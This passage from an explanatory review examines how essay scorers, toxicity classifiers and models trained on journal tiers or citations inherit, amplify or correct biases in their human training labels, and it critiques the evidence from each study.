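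They used part of the data to estimate each person's risk from all the information, including the officer's reason. In the rest, they treated half of the searches as if they had never happened. They kept the cases above a risk threshold, which they set differently by race so that African Americans made up between 80% and 95% of the people searched. They then trained new algorithms on these records and counted how many African Americans each one placed in the riskier half. As the simulated bias increased, this number fell for the algorithm trained on search results. It rose for the algorithm trained on search decisions and for one that counted everyone not searched as carrying nothing.

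The simulation shows that the predicted effects can appear in a realistic dataset of limited size. But the researchers created the bias and chose which information to hide, so the simulation can't show how often real data meet the conditions for reversal.

Data from one large company suggest that the conditions for the reversal sometimes fail. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) trained a model on the results of past interviews to predict which applicants the company would hire if it interviewed them. Black and Hispanic applicants made up 9.4% of the people human screeners chose to interview, but only 4.2% of those the model chose. The reversal requires screeners to use valuable information that is missing from the records, and a further test suggests that these screeners did not. The company had assigned applicants to screeners at random, and applicants chosen by strict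 screeners did no better afterwards than those chosen by lenient ones.

The training data contained few Black and Hispanic interviewees, so the fall to 4.2% could reflect a lack of data rather than an inherited prejudice. The share rose to 24.3% when Li and colleagues used a different model, which favoured applicants whose prospects were uncertain in order to learn more about them.

### When noisy decisions help to correct a bias

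In the worked example, removing noise made the effect of a bias worse. Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, argues that noise in past decisions can also help a model correct a bias, because inconsistent judges sometimes accept people they would usually reject. If those people succeed, the model can learn from their success.

In Cowgill's model, a recruiter repeatedly chooses one of two types of candidate to interview. The better type passes the interview with probability p₁ and the weaker type with the lower probability p₀. The recruiter is biased towards the weaker type, but random influences such as mood or the weather sometimes change the decision. As a result, the recruiter picks the better type with some probability q, which is at most one half. The training data record a success only when a candidate was interviewed and passed. Everyone else counts as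 a failure, including people who never had an interview. The average recorded success is therefore q × p₁ for the better type and (1 - q) × p₀ for the weaker type. The algorithm always picks the type with the higher average, so it picks the better type when:

q > p₀/(p₀ + p₁)

If the pass rates are 60% and 40%, the algorithm chooses the better type only if the recruiter picks it more than 40% of the time. At 45%, the recorded averages are 0.27 and 0.22, so the algorithm always chooses the better type. At 30%, they are 0.18 and 0.28, so it never does. As in the worked example, consistency then makes a biased process worse. Candidates of the better type go from 30% of interviews to none, and the overall pass rate falls from 46% to 40%.

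In these data, people who were not selected count as failures, and Rambachan and Roth predict that an algorithm inherits bias in that case. The two results are compatible because they involve different comparisons. A more biased recruiter produces a more biased algorithm, as Rambachan and Roth predict, but the algorithm may still be less biased than the recruiter.

Cowgill's prediction requires that the noise be truly random and unrelated to how well candidates would perform, and that recruiters have no useful information that the algorithm lacks. A large enough bias in how the interviews are graded would also entrench the recruiter's bias, however noisy the recruiter's decisions were. If the two types of candidate have pass rates of 60% and 40%, this happens when graders leave more than a third of the better type's successes uncredited.

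The formula also shows that the correction can help a group that judges have underrated only if that group is better. If both types were equally good, the correction would require the recruiter to pick the disfavoured type more than half of the time, which a biased recruiter by definition does not do. The algorithm would then exclude that type completely instead of treating the two equally.

Cowgill also ran a field experiment at a company hiring software engineers. An algorithm trained on past job offers overrode human screeners in randomly chosen cases. Candidates whom only the algorithm chose to interview were 14% more likely to receive an offer than those whom the screeners also chose. The interviewers did not know which group a candidate was in. The algorithm also led the company to hire more women, racial minorities and graduates of less prestigious colleges.

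This is good evidence that a model trained on past decisions can outperform the people who made them and widen access. The evidence that noise was the reason is much weaker. Cowgill attributes the gains to candidates whom recruiters had judged inconsistently, but the section on the role of noise in the 2020 draft has only a heading.

### Which results apply to evaluators that imitate judgements

Essay scorers, toxicity classifiers and reward models are usually trained directly on human judgements, so the simple label model and Rambachan and Roth's result about predicting a judge's decisions apply to them. Both imply that a model will learn a bias its raters share, as far as its inputs let it predict that bias.

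The two mechanisms that work against the raters' bias both need information beyond the ratings. Reversal requires an outcome that the biased judge did not produce, such as a loan repayment, and Cowgill's correction requires a result that arrives after the decision. An inconsistent examiner gives some essays from a disfavoured group a high mark by luck, but no later event shows whether those essays deserved it. The model therefore treats the high marks as noise and averages them with the low ones.

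Institutional outcomes can fall on either side. A journal's acceptance of a paper is a judgement, so a model trained on journal tiers imitates the decisions of editors and reviewers. Citations arrive later. If journals held papers from some countries to a higher standard, the papers they did publish from those countries would be better than average, and a model trained only on the citations of published papers could learn to favour them. But researchers also choose whom to cite, and a prejudice in those choices would break the assumption that the outcome is free of bias. (Once a model's scores influence later human judgements, the labels themselves can change, which these theories leave out.)

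### Why accuracy cannot reveal the bias

Developers usually test an evaluator by comparing its scores with human labels held out from training. If those labels have the same bias as the training labels, the evaluator does better on the test by reproducing it.

In the worked example, the model that penalises group B has a correlation of 0.72 with new human ratings, compared with 0.70 for the model that ranks candidates purely by quality. The biased model is nevertheless worse at measuring true quality, with a correlation of 0.97 compared with 1 for the other model. A developer who chose the model that agreed more closely with human ratings would pick the biased one.

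Some fairness checks have the same weakness. Calibration, a common one, requires people with the same score to have the same average outcome, whatever their group. If human ratings serve as the outcome, the biased model passes because its predictions match the average rating in both groups. The unbiased model appears to overrate group B by 0.25 points and underrate group A by the same amount. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) notes that many fairness measures assume the labels are correct, and that researchers often acknowledge possible label bias but rarely measure it.

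Adding information to a model can make it more accurate on the labels but worse at the real task. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) illustrates this with models that predict arrests as a stand-in for crime. If two people have the same number of past arrests, the one who lives in a more heavily policed area has probably committed fewer offences, because each offence there was more likely to lead to an arrest. But that person is also more likely to be arrested again. Including neighbourhood in the model therefore improves its predictions of arrests, but makes its predictions of crime worse if neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour.

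They prove that, for models in which the extra input has a simple linear effect, leaving it out improves predictions of the truth in either of two cases: given the other inputs, it is unrelated to the truth, or it is related to the label and the truth in opposite directions. Group membership in the worked example is the first case, because once quality is known, it adds no information about quality but still predicts a lower rating. If the labels contained only independent noise, extra information would generally help.

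High accuracy in predicting past decisions may be a sign that an algorithm has copied their bias. In Cowgill's model, an algorithm fits past decisions best when recruiters were biased and perfectly consistent, and it then copies their bias exactly. It fits poorly when recruiters were inconsistent enough for it to correct their bias, so developers who look for a good fit may avoid the cases in which an algorithm could help most.

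An independent measure of quality could expose the bias. In the worked example, the group B members selected by the biased model have an average quality of 2.00, compared with 1.58 for group A, because they needed higher quality to be selected. Arbuzov cautions that such a gap does not prove bias if the groups also differ in average quality. An independent measure is often hard to find for an essay or a chatbot's answer, which is why developers asked people to judge the quality.

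## Essay scorers and toxicity classifiers compared with their human raters

Researchers often have both a human label and a model's score for the same student essay or online comment, so they can check whether gaps between groups are larger or smaller in the model's scores. Models trained to score essays and spoken answers mostly reproduce the gaps in their raters' marks, and several show slightly larger ones. An older scoring program instead favoured a group that its raters had marked low. The best evidence that models inherit bias comes from toxicity classifiers, which were trained on labels that linked African American Language (AAL) with offensiveness.

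Nearly all of these studies use the human raters as the yardstick, although the raters may be biased themselves.

### Two measures of agreement

The *standardised mean difference* is the gap between two average scores divided by their standard deviation. Ramineni, Williamson and Weng (2014), in *Understanding Average Score Differences Between e-rater and Humans*, give figures for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools. On one writing task, essays from mainland China averaged 2.96 from human raters and 3.41 from e-rater, a scoring program. The standard deviations were 0.58 and 0.76, so:

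combined standard deviation = √((0.58² + 0.76²)/2) = 0.676

standardised mean difference = (3.41 - 2.96)/0.676 = 0.67

The published figure is 0.68, presumably because it comes from unrounded averages. Researchers use the same measure for the gap between two groups of writers.

*Quadratic weighted kappa* measures how closely two sets of marks agree on individual essays:

kappa = 1 - (average squared gap between the two marks for the same essay)/(average squared gap if the marks were paired at random)

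A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The gap between two scores is squared, so a disagreement of two points counts four times as much as a disagreement of one. *Can Language Models Guess Your Identity?* (Kwako and Ormerod, 2024) cites common guidelines for automated scoring, which call for a kappa of at least 0.7 and a standardised mean difference of at most 0.15.

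Kappa is a poor guide to fairness. The TOEFL scorer that Gayed tested met the guideline with a kappa of 0.702, although it favoured some language groups over others. Kappa also depends on how widely a group's marks are spread. For German speakers it was 0.531, even though the scorer put 76.5% of their essays in the right band, close to the average for all groups. Few German speakers had low marks, so marks paired at random would also have agreed fairly often, which lowers kappa.

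### e-rater and essays from mainland China

Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE and TOEFL, built its essay scorer, e-rater, long before today's language models. E-rater measures features such as grammatical errors, vocabulary and organisation, and combines them using weights fitted to human raters' scores.

Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali (2014), in *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays*, a summary of their 2012 article, found that e-rater and human raters gave almost identical average scores to most groups. The main exception was mainland China, whose test takers received much higher scores from e-rater. The figures from Ramineni, Williamson and Weng show the same pattern:

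| Group | Human average | e-rater average | Standardised mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | 2.96 | 3.41 | 0.68 |
| Taiwan | 2.76 | 2.73 | -0.06 |
| Korea | 2.81 | 2.84 | 0.02 |
| Japan | 3.18 | 3.16 | -0.02 |
| India | 2.99 | 3.06 | 0.09 |
| African American | 3.53 | 3.46 | -0.09 |
| White | 4.00 | 3.97 | -0.04 |

Human raters scored essays from mainland China 1.04 points lower than those of White test takers, while e-rater scored them 0.56 points lower. The writers' first language can't fully explain this, because test takers in Taiwan have the same first language.

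Essays from mainland China were longer than average and contained more language errors, but e-rater gave them high scores for organisation and vocabulary. Five expert raters re-marked some of the essays on which e-rater and the original raters disagreed most. Ramineni, Williamson and Weng concluded from this review that e-rater was too lenient on errors and gave too much weight to length and sometimes too little to content. Bridgeman and colleagues suspected that some test takers had memorised generic passages, which e-rater could not recognise as off-topic. The gap between e-rater and human scores was smaller on a second task, analysing an argument, which supports this explanation because such passages are harder to use there.

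The raters did not have this bias. Longer and better organised essays presumably earn higher marks in general, so e-rater learned to reward those features and did so even where the raters had not. On the second task, e-rater also gave African American test takers lower scores than the raters did (about 3.1 compared with 3.3).

The comparison alone doesn't prove that the raters were right. Ramineni and Williamson (2018), in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, considered whether e-rater, the human scoring or both were at fault. They found that raters seemed to apply conditional rules, whereas e-rater added up weighted features. None of this changed anyone's reported GRE score, because ETS used e-rater only to check the human score and called in a second rater when the two disagreed.

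### Language models trained on essay marks

Gayed's scorer gave higher marks to speakers of European languages than to speakers of East Asian languages when human raters had put them in the same band. The order of the eleven language groups was nearly the same in all three bands, with rank correlations between 0.88 and 0.96. The scorer placed German speakers 0.55 within-band standard deviations above the average and Japanese and Korean speakers 0.34 below it.

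Because of these differences, the scorer put some essays in a different band from the examiners. Among essays that examiners rated high, the scorer agreed on 86% of those by German speakers and 52% of those by Japanese speakers. Examiners rated 188 essays by Japanese speakers high, and Gayed's figures imply that the scorer rated at most 152 high, which is at least 19% fewer. Across all groups, the scorer rated 10% fewer essays high than the examiners did.

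Even a perfect scorer would have shown some gap within the bands, because human marks contain noise. Examiners put only 15 of the 1,100 German speakers' essays in the low band, compared with 233 of the Japanese speakers'. A German speaker's essay in that band is therefore more likely than a Japanese speaker's to be a better essay that was marked harshly, and a scorer that marked it accurately would appear to favour German speakers. Stelmakh and colleagues identified the same problem in peer review.

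A rough calculation gives an idea of the size of this effect. Suppose that the marks in each region follow a bell curve that fits the published band shares, and that a fifth of the variance in each region's marks is noise. The gap that a perfect, unbiased scorer would show within a band is then:

0.8 × (gap in human marks within the band) + 0.2 × (gap in human marks overall)

The European group's overall average would be about 0.49 points higher. Within the medium band, its human marks would be about 0.09 points higher, which gives an expected gap of 0.17. The expected gap is about 0.11 in the low band and 0.25 in the high band. The gaps that Gayed measured were all larger, at 0.21 (low), 0.33 (medium) and 0.30 (high). On these assumptions, noise and the width of the bands would account for about half of the gap in the lower two bands and most of it in the high band. The rest could come from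 bias or from marks that do not follow a bell curve.

ETS's unpublished original marks would remove the problem of wide bands, and a second human rating would help with the noise. The only two essays that examiners rated low and the scorer rated high were by French speakers, and both break off mid-sentence in the public data. The examiners may have read a different text from the one the scorer was given, which would be another weakness in using their ratings to judge the scorer.

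Liu, Qi and Lu (2025), whose study Gayed summarises, trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on 2,640 essays from the same TOEFL collection and tested it on 880 others, 220 each by speakers of Chinese, French, German and Spanish. They compared average scores for each group, which largely cancels out random noise in individual marks. The model was more lenient than the human raters towards all four groups, and most of all towards German speakers (standardised mean difference of 0.29). It met ETS's reliability thresholds only for Spanish speakers.

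Gayed treats the overlap between the training and test material as a weakness, because it leaves open how the model would score essays on new topics or from new groups. But the overlap helps test whether the model inherited its raters' bias. The labels for both sets came from the same testing programme, so a model that had merely copied its raters' preferences should have matched their average score for each group. The model was more lenient towards German speakers than the raters were, and that extra leniency must have another source.

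German speakers already had the largest share of high marks in the collection, so the model widened their lead. It amplified the raters' bias if they had overrated German speakers, or introduced a new bias if their marks were fair. Gayed's scorer also favoured German speakers most, although it used a different base model and different training essays, so the pattern is less likely to be an accident of one training run.

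Kwako and Ormerod looked for similar effects in essays by American school students. They trained XLNet, an earlier language model, on marks from PERSUADE, a public collection of 25,488 essays, and tested it on 10,356 of them. XLNet agreed with the human marks more closely (kappa 0.864) than two human raters agreed with each other (0.745). Kwako and Ormerod then compared students from different groups whose essays had received the same human mark. XLNet scored Black students 0.07 standard deviations below White students, and girls 0.06 above boys. The human marks differed in the same directions, and Kwako and Ormerod conclude that the model magnified those gaps. XLNet also scored students still learning English 0.10 below other students, but this difference was not statistically significant.

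Matching students on a noisy mark creates the same problem as comparing them within a band. If a fifth of the variance in marks is noise and the human marks show a gap of 0.35 standard deviations, even an unbiased model would show a gap of about 0.07 between matched students. The study is therefore good evidence that XLNet reproduced the human gaps, but weak evidence that it enlarged them.

Kwako and Ormerod also found that the features XLNet used for scoring usually revealed little about who had written an essay. On one topic, distance learning, however, a simple model could identify English learners from these features quite accurately (kappa 0.75). XLNet's scorer therefore had the information needed to penalize English learners, but this result doesn't show whether it used that information.

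### A test with an outside measure of English

In *Does BERT Exacerbate Gender or L1 Biases in Automated English Speaking Assessment?*, Kwako, Wan and colleagues (2023) studied an English test for school students in seven US states, in which students record spoken answers and human raters mark them. To account for ability without relying on those marks, the researchers compared students who had done equally well on the listening, reading and writing parts of the test. They then trained BERT, an early language model from Google, on the raters' marks for half of about 15,000 students and tested it on the other half.

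In grades 9 to 12, human raters gave Spanish speakers lower marks for speaking than speakers of nearly all of the nine other languages or language groups with similar results on the rest of the test. The average gap, ignoring its direction, was 0.196 standard deviations, which testing organisations class as moderate. BERT's scores showed the same pattern, with an average gap 0.025 larger (95% confidence interval 0.011 to 0.039). In grades 2 and 3, the clearest gaps were lower marks for speakers of Marshallese and Mayan languages, and BERT's scores were again close to the raters'.

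The raters heard the recordings, but BERT received only automatic transcripts. Removing the sound did not reduce the gaps, so something in the students' words must have predicted the gaps. Raters may still have reacted to accents, since students with different accents may also use different words.

This is stronger evidence of inheritance than agreement with raters alone, because the gaps remain after accounting for an independent measure of students' English. It is not proof, because Spanish speakers may really have been weaker at speaking than at reading and writing, in which case the raters' and BERT's scores both reflected a real difference in ability.

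The increase is small but statistically significant. Part of it could arise because a model's scores often vary less than noisy human marks, as in the earlier example of selection. If BERT's scores had a standard deviation 11% smaller than the raters', the same gap in points would equal about 0.22 standard deviations instead of 0.196.

### Prompted models

Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, tested a prompted evaluator, OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 5,592 essays on six topics from the same PERSUADE collection. They gave it the marking guide and three marked examples, and asked it to score the essays. In separate sessions, they asked it to guess whether each writer was a native English speaker. It guessed correctly for about 82% of the essays on which it gave a definite answer. GPT-4o's scores agreed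 with the human marks much less than the trained XLNet's did (kappa 0.629 against 0.864), though the two studies tested different sets of essays.

When GPT-4o correctly identified the writer's background, its scores were on average 0.213 points further from the human marks for non-native speakers than for native speakers, on a six-point scale. When it misidentified the background or was uncertain, its scores were 0.044 points further from the human marks for native speakers. Yang and colleagues conclude that scoring errors for non-native speakers increase when the model identifies them as non-native.

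GPT-4o guessed whether each writer was a native speaker and scored the essay in separate sessions, so the guess may not have influenced the score. GPT-4o may instead be less accurate on essays that read as non-native, whoever wrote them, which would explain both results. The native speakers it misjudged presumably wrote essays that read as non-native, and the non-native speakers it failed to recognise wrote essays that read as native. The average error measures only how far GPT-4o's scores were from the raters' scores, so it doesn't show whether the model was too harsh or too generous.

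Such errors could arise because models and raters weigh features of an essay differently. *Divergent Preferences Between Human Raters and Large Language Models* (2026) analysed 505 English essays by Chinese high-school students. Qwen, a Chinese language model, gave more weight than human raters to accurate grammar, advanced vocabulary and complex sentences, while the raters tolerated minor errors and paid more attention to content and presentation. E-rater differed from human raters in the opposite direction, as it was too lenient on errors.

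Neither study shows a model inheriting bias from the human marks. GPT-4o received only three of those marks as examples, and its errors are defined as differences from the raters' marks. Yang and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Yancey and colleagues in which the bias in GPT-4's essay scores did not differ significantly between first-language groups, so the problem may depend on the model and the essays.

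### Toxicity labels and African American Language

Social media companies use toxicity classifiers to find abusive posts, and developers usually train them on posts that people have labelled as offensive or acceptable. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) used software to estimate how likely each tweet in two widely used labelled collections was to be in AAL. This estimate correlated with the label "offensive" in one collection (0.42) and with the label "abusive" in the other (0.35).

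Sap and colleagues found in an experiment that raters were less likely to call an AAL tweet offensive after being told about its dialect. The wording was the same, so at least some of the original judgements reflected a misreading of the dialect. Some of the correlation could still arise because the AAL tweets in these collections really were more offensive.

The researchers then trained classifiers on each collection. One classifier wrongly flagged 46% of the AAL tweets that its human raters had labelled inoffensive, compared with 9% of such tweets in English more typical of White users. It had learned that AAL tweets were usually labelled offensive and extended that pattern to the exceptions, much as an essay scorer might move a mark towards the average for a writer's language group.

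In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) found the same bias in five classifiers, each trained on a different collection of labelled tweets. When run on other tweets, all five flagged those in AAL as abusive more often than those in standard American English. The disparities generally remained when the researchers compared only tweets containing the same keyword, so a few common words could not explain them all.

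These classifiers used counts of words and short phrases, without a base model, so the bias must have come from the labelled collections, though the raters may not be the only source. Researchers often gather such tweets by searching for offensive terms. If a search finds mostly hostile tweets in AAL but a more ordinary mixture in standard English, a classifier will learn to associate AAL with abuse even if every label is correct.

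Together, the two studies provide most of the evidence needed to show inheritance. They found biased labels and classifiers with the same bias, and one set of tests used classifiers without a base model. Neither study retrained a classifier on corrected labels for the same tweets, which would have separated the raters' effect on the bias from that of the search terms.

Raters also disagree in systematic ways. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked raters to judge the toxicity of posts and to report their own political and racial attitudes. More conservative raters, and those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, were more likely to rate African American Language as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. The study also found that scores from Perspective, a widely used toxicity detector, matched the ratings of people with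 some attitudes better than those of others. If a developer averages raters' labels, the classifier is therefore trained and tested on labels that reflect the mix of attitudes among the raters hired.

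## Models trained on publication and citation records

Journal publications and citations record how a scientific field judges its papers. Unlike essay ratings and toxicity annotations, these records are not produced at a developer's request. Two systems from 2026 learned from such records to predict how a field would receive a piece of research. Both do much better than chance, but that result does not show what they learned.

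### Predicting a journal's tier from a research idea

Gong and colleagues trained models in eight social sciences, using four journal tiers as the labels in each field: exceptional, strong, fair and limited. A language model condensed each article into a "pitch" of 120 to 150 words that left out the results and the names of the authors and journal. The language model was told to keep the authors' terms and not to improve a weak argument.

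Each field had its own models, trained on between 2,094 and 5,593 pitches to name a pitch's tier in one word. The researchers tested them on 200 new pitches per field (120 in management). The test pitches were split evenly among four tiers, so random guessing would be right about 25% of the time.

| Field | Best trained model | Best model without this training |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 85.5% | 33.5% |
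| Economics | 69.5% | 44.5% |
| Communication | 67.5% | 31.5% |
| Sociology | 65.5% | 31.9% |
| Management | 59.2% | 38.8% |
| Political science | 58.5% | 35.0% |
| Business and finance | 55.5% | 33.5% |
| Public administration | 55.0% | 30.0% |

In management, 48 journal editors and editorial board members also rated the pitches. Individual experts chose the journal's tier 36.2% of the time on average. Their majority vote matched it 41.6% of the time, excluding the 31 pitches on which they tied. The best trained model reached 59.2%, and the prompted models averaged 31.1%.

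These figures don't show that the model judges ideas better than editors do. The researchers asked the experts to rate the quality of each idea, but counted an answer as correct only if it matched the journal's tier. The model had been trained on 4,479 examples of ideas matched to journal tiers, so copying any bias in the journals' choices would have raised its accuracy.

### What a pitch still reveals

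A pitch without names still contains the topic, the theory, the authors' phrasing and often the country or region they studied. It can also reveal the method. Gong and colleagues write that they removed methods, but one of their sample pitches describes an experiment on job applicants who list gaming or volleyball on their CVs, and another a three-wave survey of employees and their partners. A model could therefore learn a field's preference for some methods over others. *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* (2026) notes that experts give qualitative research lower scores, and that whether this is a bias is perhaps a philosophical question.

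A pitch's topic may be enough to identify the journal. In psychology, the *Journal of Environmental Psychology* is in the strong tier, the *Journal of Happiness Studies* and *Psychology of Women Quarterly* are in the fair tier, and *Psychology of Religion and Spirituality* is in the limited tier. The training and test pitches came from the same set of journals, so a model could learn that pitches about happiness are usually "fair" without assessing any of them. This might help explain the 85.5% accuracy in psychology, which Gong and colleagues attribute to the field's standardised publishing conventions.

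The researchers argue that such surface cues can't explain their results, because models without the special training stayed near chance even though they had probably been trained on text about journals' reputations. But those models weren't told how the team had sorted the journals into tiers. In a side test, the researchers listed prestigious journals in the instructions. They left this version out of their main comparison because the models often used a pitch's topic and style to guess which journals might publish it. Even with the lists, these models did much worse than the specially trained ones, but the latter had trained on thousands of examples and could have learned in far more detail which topics matched which tiers.

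Other tests suggest that much of what the models learned was specific to one field. Four models trained on management averaged between 32.4% and 37.9% accuracy in the other seven fields. The best of them reached 43.5% in psychology, about half the accuracy of the model trained on psychology. A general ability to recognise good ideas should have transferred better, although fields may also have different standards.

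Wording and context mattered too, at least for small models. When the researchers cut the management pitches to 40–60 words, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano fell from 57.5% to 33.3%. The larger GPT-4.1 fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%, so it relied less on the details that the shorter version left out. Neither result shows which details the models used. Testing the models on journals absent from their training data would help to distinguish judging an idea from recognising a journal's usual topics.

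### Who chose the journal tiers

The research team is based at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and its own experts sorted 19 management journals into tiers. In the other fields, outside experts nominated journals for each tier. The team checked the nominations against citation figures, published rankings and lists of flagship journals, and made the final decisions. For psychology, political science and sociology, the flagship lists came from American associations. For economics and finance, the team also used British, Australian and German rankings. Only journals indexed in Web of Science, a commercial database, were eligible.

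The places named in the journals' titles show a clear pattern across the eight fields:

| Tier | Titles containing "American" (for the United States) | Titles naming another country, city or region |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptional | 5 | 0 |
| Strong | 5 | 3 |
| Fair | 2 | 8 |
| Limited | 0 | 14 |

The three journals in the strong tier all have "European" in their titles. The limited tier includes the *Asian Journal of Communication*, the *Swiss Political Science Review*, the *Journal of Chinese Governance* and *Borsa Istanbul Review*. It also includes all the journals with Spanish, German or Romanian titles, such as *Revista Latina de Comunicación Social*.

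Journal titles are only a rough guide, because a journal with "American" in its name can publish research from anywhere. The ranking may also reflect real differences in average quality. But Gong and colleagues defined the limited tier to include regional, specialised and new journals, as well as journals that belong mainly to another field, and the model's instructions describe work in that tier as making a "weak contribution". A sound study of Swiss elections in the *Swiss Political Science Review* therefore gets the same label as a poor one. If the label is meant to measure the quality of an idea, this is label bias, and it came from how the tiers were defined as well as from reviewers' decisions.

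A pitch about Swiss elections would usually mention Switzerland, so a model could learn to associate the country with the lowest tier. Nobody has measured whether the models learned this association. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that their models may inherit biases towards dominant paradigms and towards incremental over novel work.

They suggest that journals could use a model's most confident predictions to reject or fast-track submissions, and leave the uncertain cases to reviewers. The most confident tenth of predictions were right 94.6% of the time on average. But a model could make a confident and "correct" prediction simply because a paper's topic appears almost exclusively in low-tier journals, whatever the merit of the idea.

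### Predicting which paper gets more citations

Tong and colleagues trained their model, Scientific Judge, to compare two papers. They started with 2.1 million papers from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before peer review. They paired papers by narrow category and date, and treated the more cited paper in each pair as the correct choice. The citation gap had to be at least eight and at least 30% of the higher count, so 20 and 12 citations were far enough apart, but 30 and 22 were not.

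The training set contained 720,341 pairs of papers, 83% of them in physics. Scientific Judge read the titles, abstracts and dates of both papers, wrote out its reasoning and chose one. It received a reward of 1 for a correct choice and 0 for a wrong one, and training strengthened the patterns of reasoning that earned rewards.

In tests, an answer counted only if the model chose the same, correct paper in both orders, so a model that always picked the first paper would have scored zero. The largest Qwen3 version improved on every measure:

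| What decided the better paper | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers up to 2024 | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Review scores at ICLR | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |
| Citations, biology papers | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |

The test pairs were generally easier than the training pairs. In the main test, the papers in each pair differed in citations by at least 32 and by at least 50%. The ICLR pairs came from the highest- and lowest-rated tenths of submissions, with a median gap of 6.1 points on a ten-point scale. The results are therefore little evidence of how well the model separates two papers of similar standing.

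Scientific Judge's base model could already predict citations fairly well before it was trained on citation labels. GPT-5.4, which was only prompted, scored 81.6% on the main test, almost as high as Scientific Judge, though its training data may have included evidence of some papers' later reputations. If Scientific Judge favours research on certain countries or languages, part of that preference may have come from the base model rather than the citation labels. In the study of journal tiers, by contrast, nearly all of the models' accuracy came from the labels.

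The success on review scores shows that the model learned something that citations and reviews share. This could be quality or a preference shared by reviewers and citing authors, such as one for fashionable topics. Institutional prestige is a less likely explanation, because *An Open Review of OpenReview* (2020) found no meaningful trend between an institution's rank and its papers' review scores at this conference. However, papers from top-ten institutions were more likely to be accepted than others with the same scores.

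### What matching leaves in the labels

Matching papers by field removes citation differences between fields, but not those between countries within a field. Rungta, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Geographic Citation Gaps in NLP Research*, analysed 70,000 papers on natural language processing. They found large differences in citations between countries, even after accounting for the subfield and the conference or journal. Some of these differences may reflect quality, but any bias in them will remain in pairs matched by field and date.

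The minimum gap of eight citations also means that a paper with fewer than eight can enter the training data only as the loser. If papers about a little-studied language rarely receive eight citations, they will almost always appear as losers, and the model will have few examples of a good paper on that language beating a poor one on a more popular subject.

Tong and colleagues also ran two tests with more closely matched papers. One used 541 pairs in which both papers came from the same computer scientist, the same quarter and the same narrow category. The other used 245 pairs of papers on very similar topics, as measured by embeddings of their titles and abstracts. In both tests, training improved the two Qwen3 models by 8.3 to 11.8 percentage points. The models therefore learned more than signs of an author's prestige or a popular topic.

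The tests can't show that the model is free of bias. Suppose that it adds a bonus, b, to papers with signs of coming from a favoured country:

score = quality + b × signs of the favoured country

If both papers come from the same person and contain the same signs, the bonus is equal on both sides and cancels out, so the model gets the same result on this test whether b is zero or very large. A teacher who marks down one dialect can still pick out the better of two essays by the same student. The pairs matched on topic had different authors, so signs of an author's country could still have helped the model on those pairs.

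The same-author test also covered only researchers from CSRankings, a ranking of computer science departments based on faculty publications, although most of the training data was in physics. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that citations may contain biases across fields and topics, and that their controls cannot remove all of them. Gong and colleagues criticize citations more strongly, arguing that they depend on a journal's prestige and on authors' networks. Their own labels don't require waiting for citations to accumulate, but they are based entirely on journal prestige.

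### Training a model to propose ideas

Tong and colleagues then used Scientific Judge to train a second model, Scientific Thinker, to propose research. Scientific Thinker generated several ideas for follow-up work from a highly cited paper. Scientific Judge compared every pair of ideas, and each idea's reward was the share of comparisons it won.

After training, the larger Scientific Thinker's ideas beat those of its untrained version 81.5% of the time. When Tong and colleagues used an untrained Qwen3 model as the judge instead, the figure was 73.0%. About three-quarters of the improvement over 50% therefore occurred without any citation labels.

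Three other language models decided these contests and were instructed to choose the idea that would receive more citations. The win rates therefore show that Scientific Thinker learned to write ideas that language models predict will be cited. Nobody tested whether the ideas worked. If the three evaluators shared a preference for certain topics or regions, that preference could pass from citations to Scientific Judge and then to the ideas without affecting the win rate.

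### Learning one researcher's taste

Journal tiers and citations combine the judgements of many people, who often disagree. *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (2026) found that differences between judges accounted for 25% of the variation in ratings of published research, compared with 14% for differences between papers and journals.

In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (October 2026), Fan, Wang and colleagues tried to model individual researchers instead. Their system scores every proposal on six criteria, including novelty, generality and depth. It starts with shared preferences derived from the verdicts of a panel of language models, then adjusts the weight of each criterion and adds rules for special cases to fit one person's choices. Seven researchers in quantum algorithms each made 15 choices between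 pairs of proposals for this adjustment and another ten for testing.

The system scored 0.693 on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives more weight to choices the researchers felt sure about, while the best competing method scored 0.642. But the shared preferences alone scored 0.680, so adjusting the system to individual researchers added only 0.013, or roughly one of the 70 test pairs. Some individual differences were real, since two researchers made opposite choices on the same pairs and the adjusted system predicted more of these conflicts.

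Fan and colleagues also replaced their shared starting point with Scientific Judge, which scored 0.644 after the same personal training. The gap is only three or four test pairs, but it fits their conclusion that 15 choices do not fully overwrite the starting point. A personal model built on Scientific Judge could therefore still give a researcher rankings that reflect biases in citations.

Training a model to imitate one researcher's taste also changes what counts as an error. If the researcher prefers studies of English to studies of Amharic, the model should reproduce that preference. The same preference would be a bias in a model meant to measure the quality of research.

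### An audit by country and language

Neither Gong and colleagues nor Tong and colleagues break down their results by country or language, and nobody appears to have published an independent audit of their models. *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (2026) covers six disciplines and balances its 300 papers across journal tiers, but it would not replace such an audit because its scores include citation impact and journal impact. A model could score well by copying the preferences an audit should look for.

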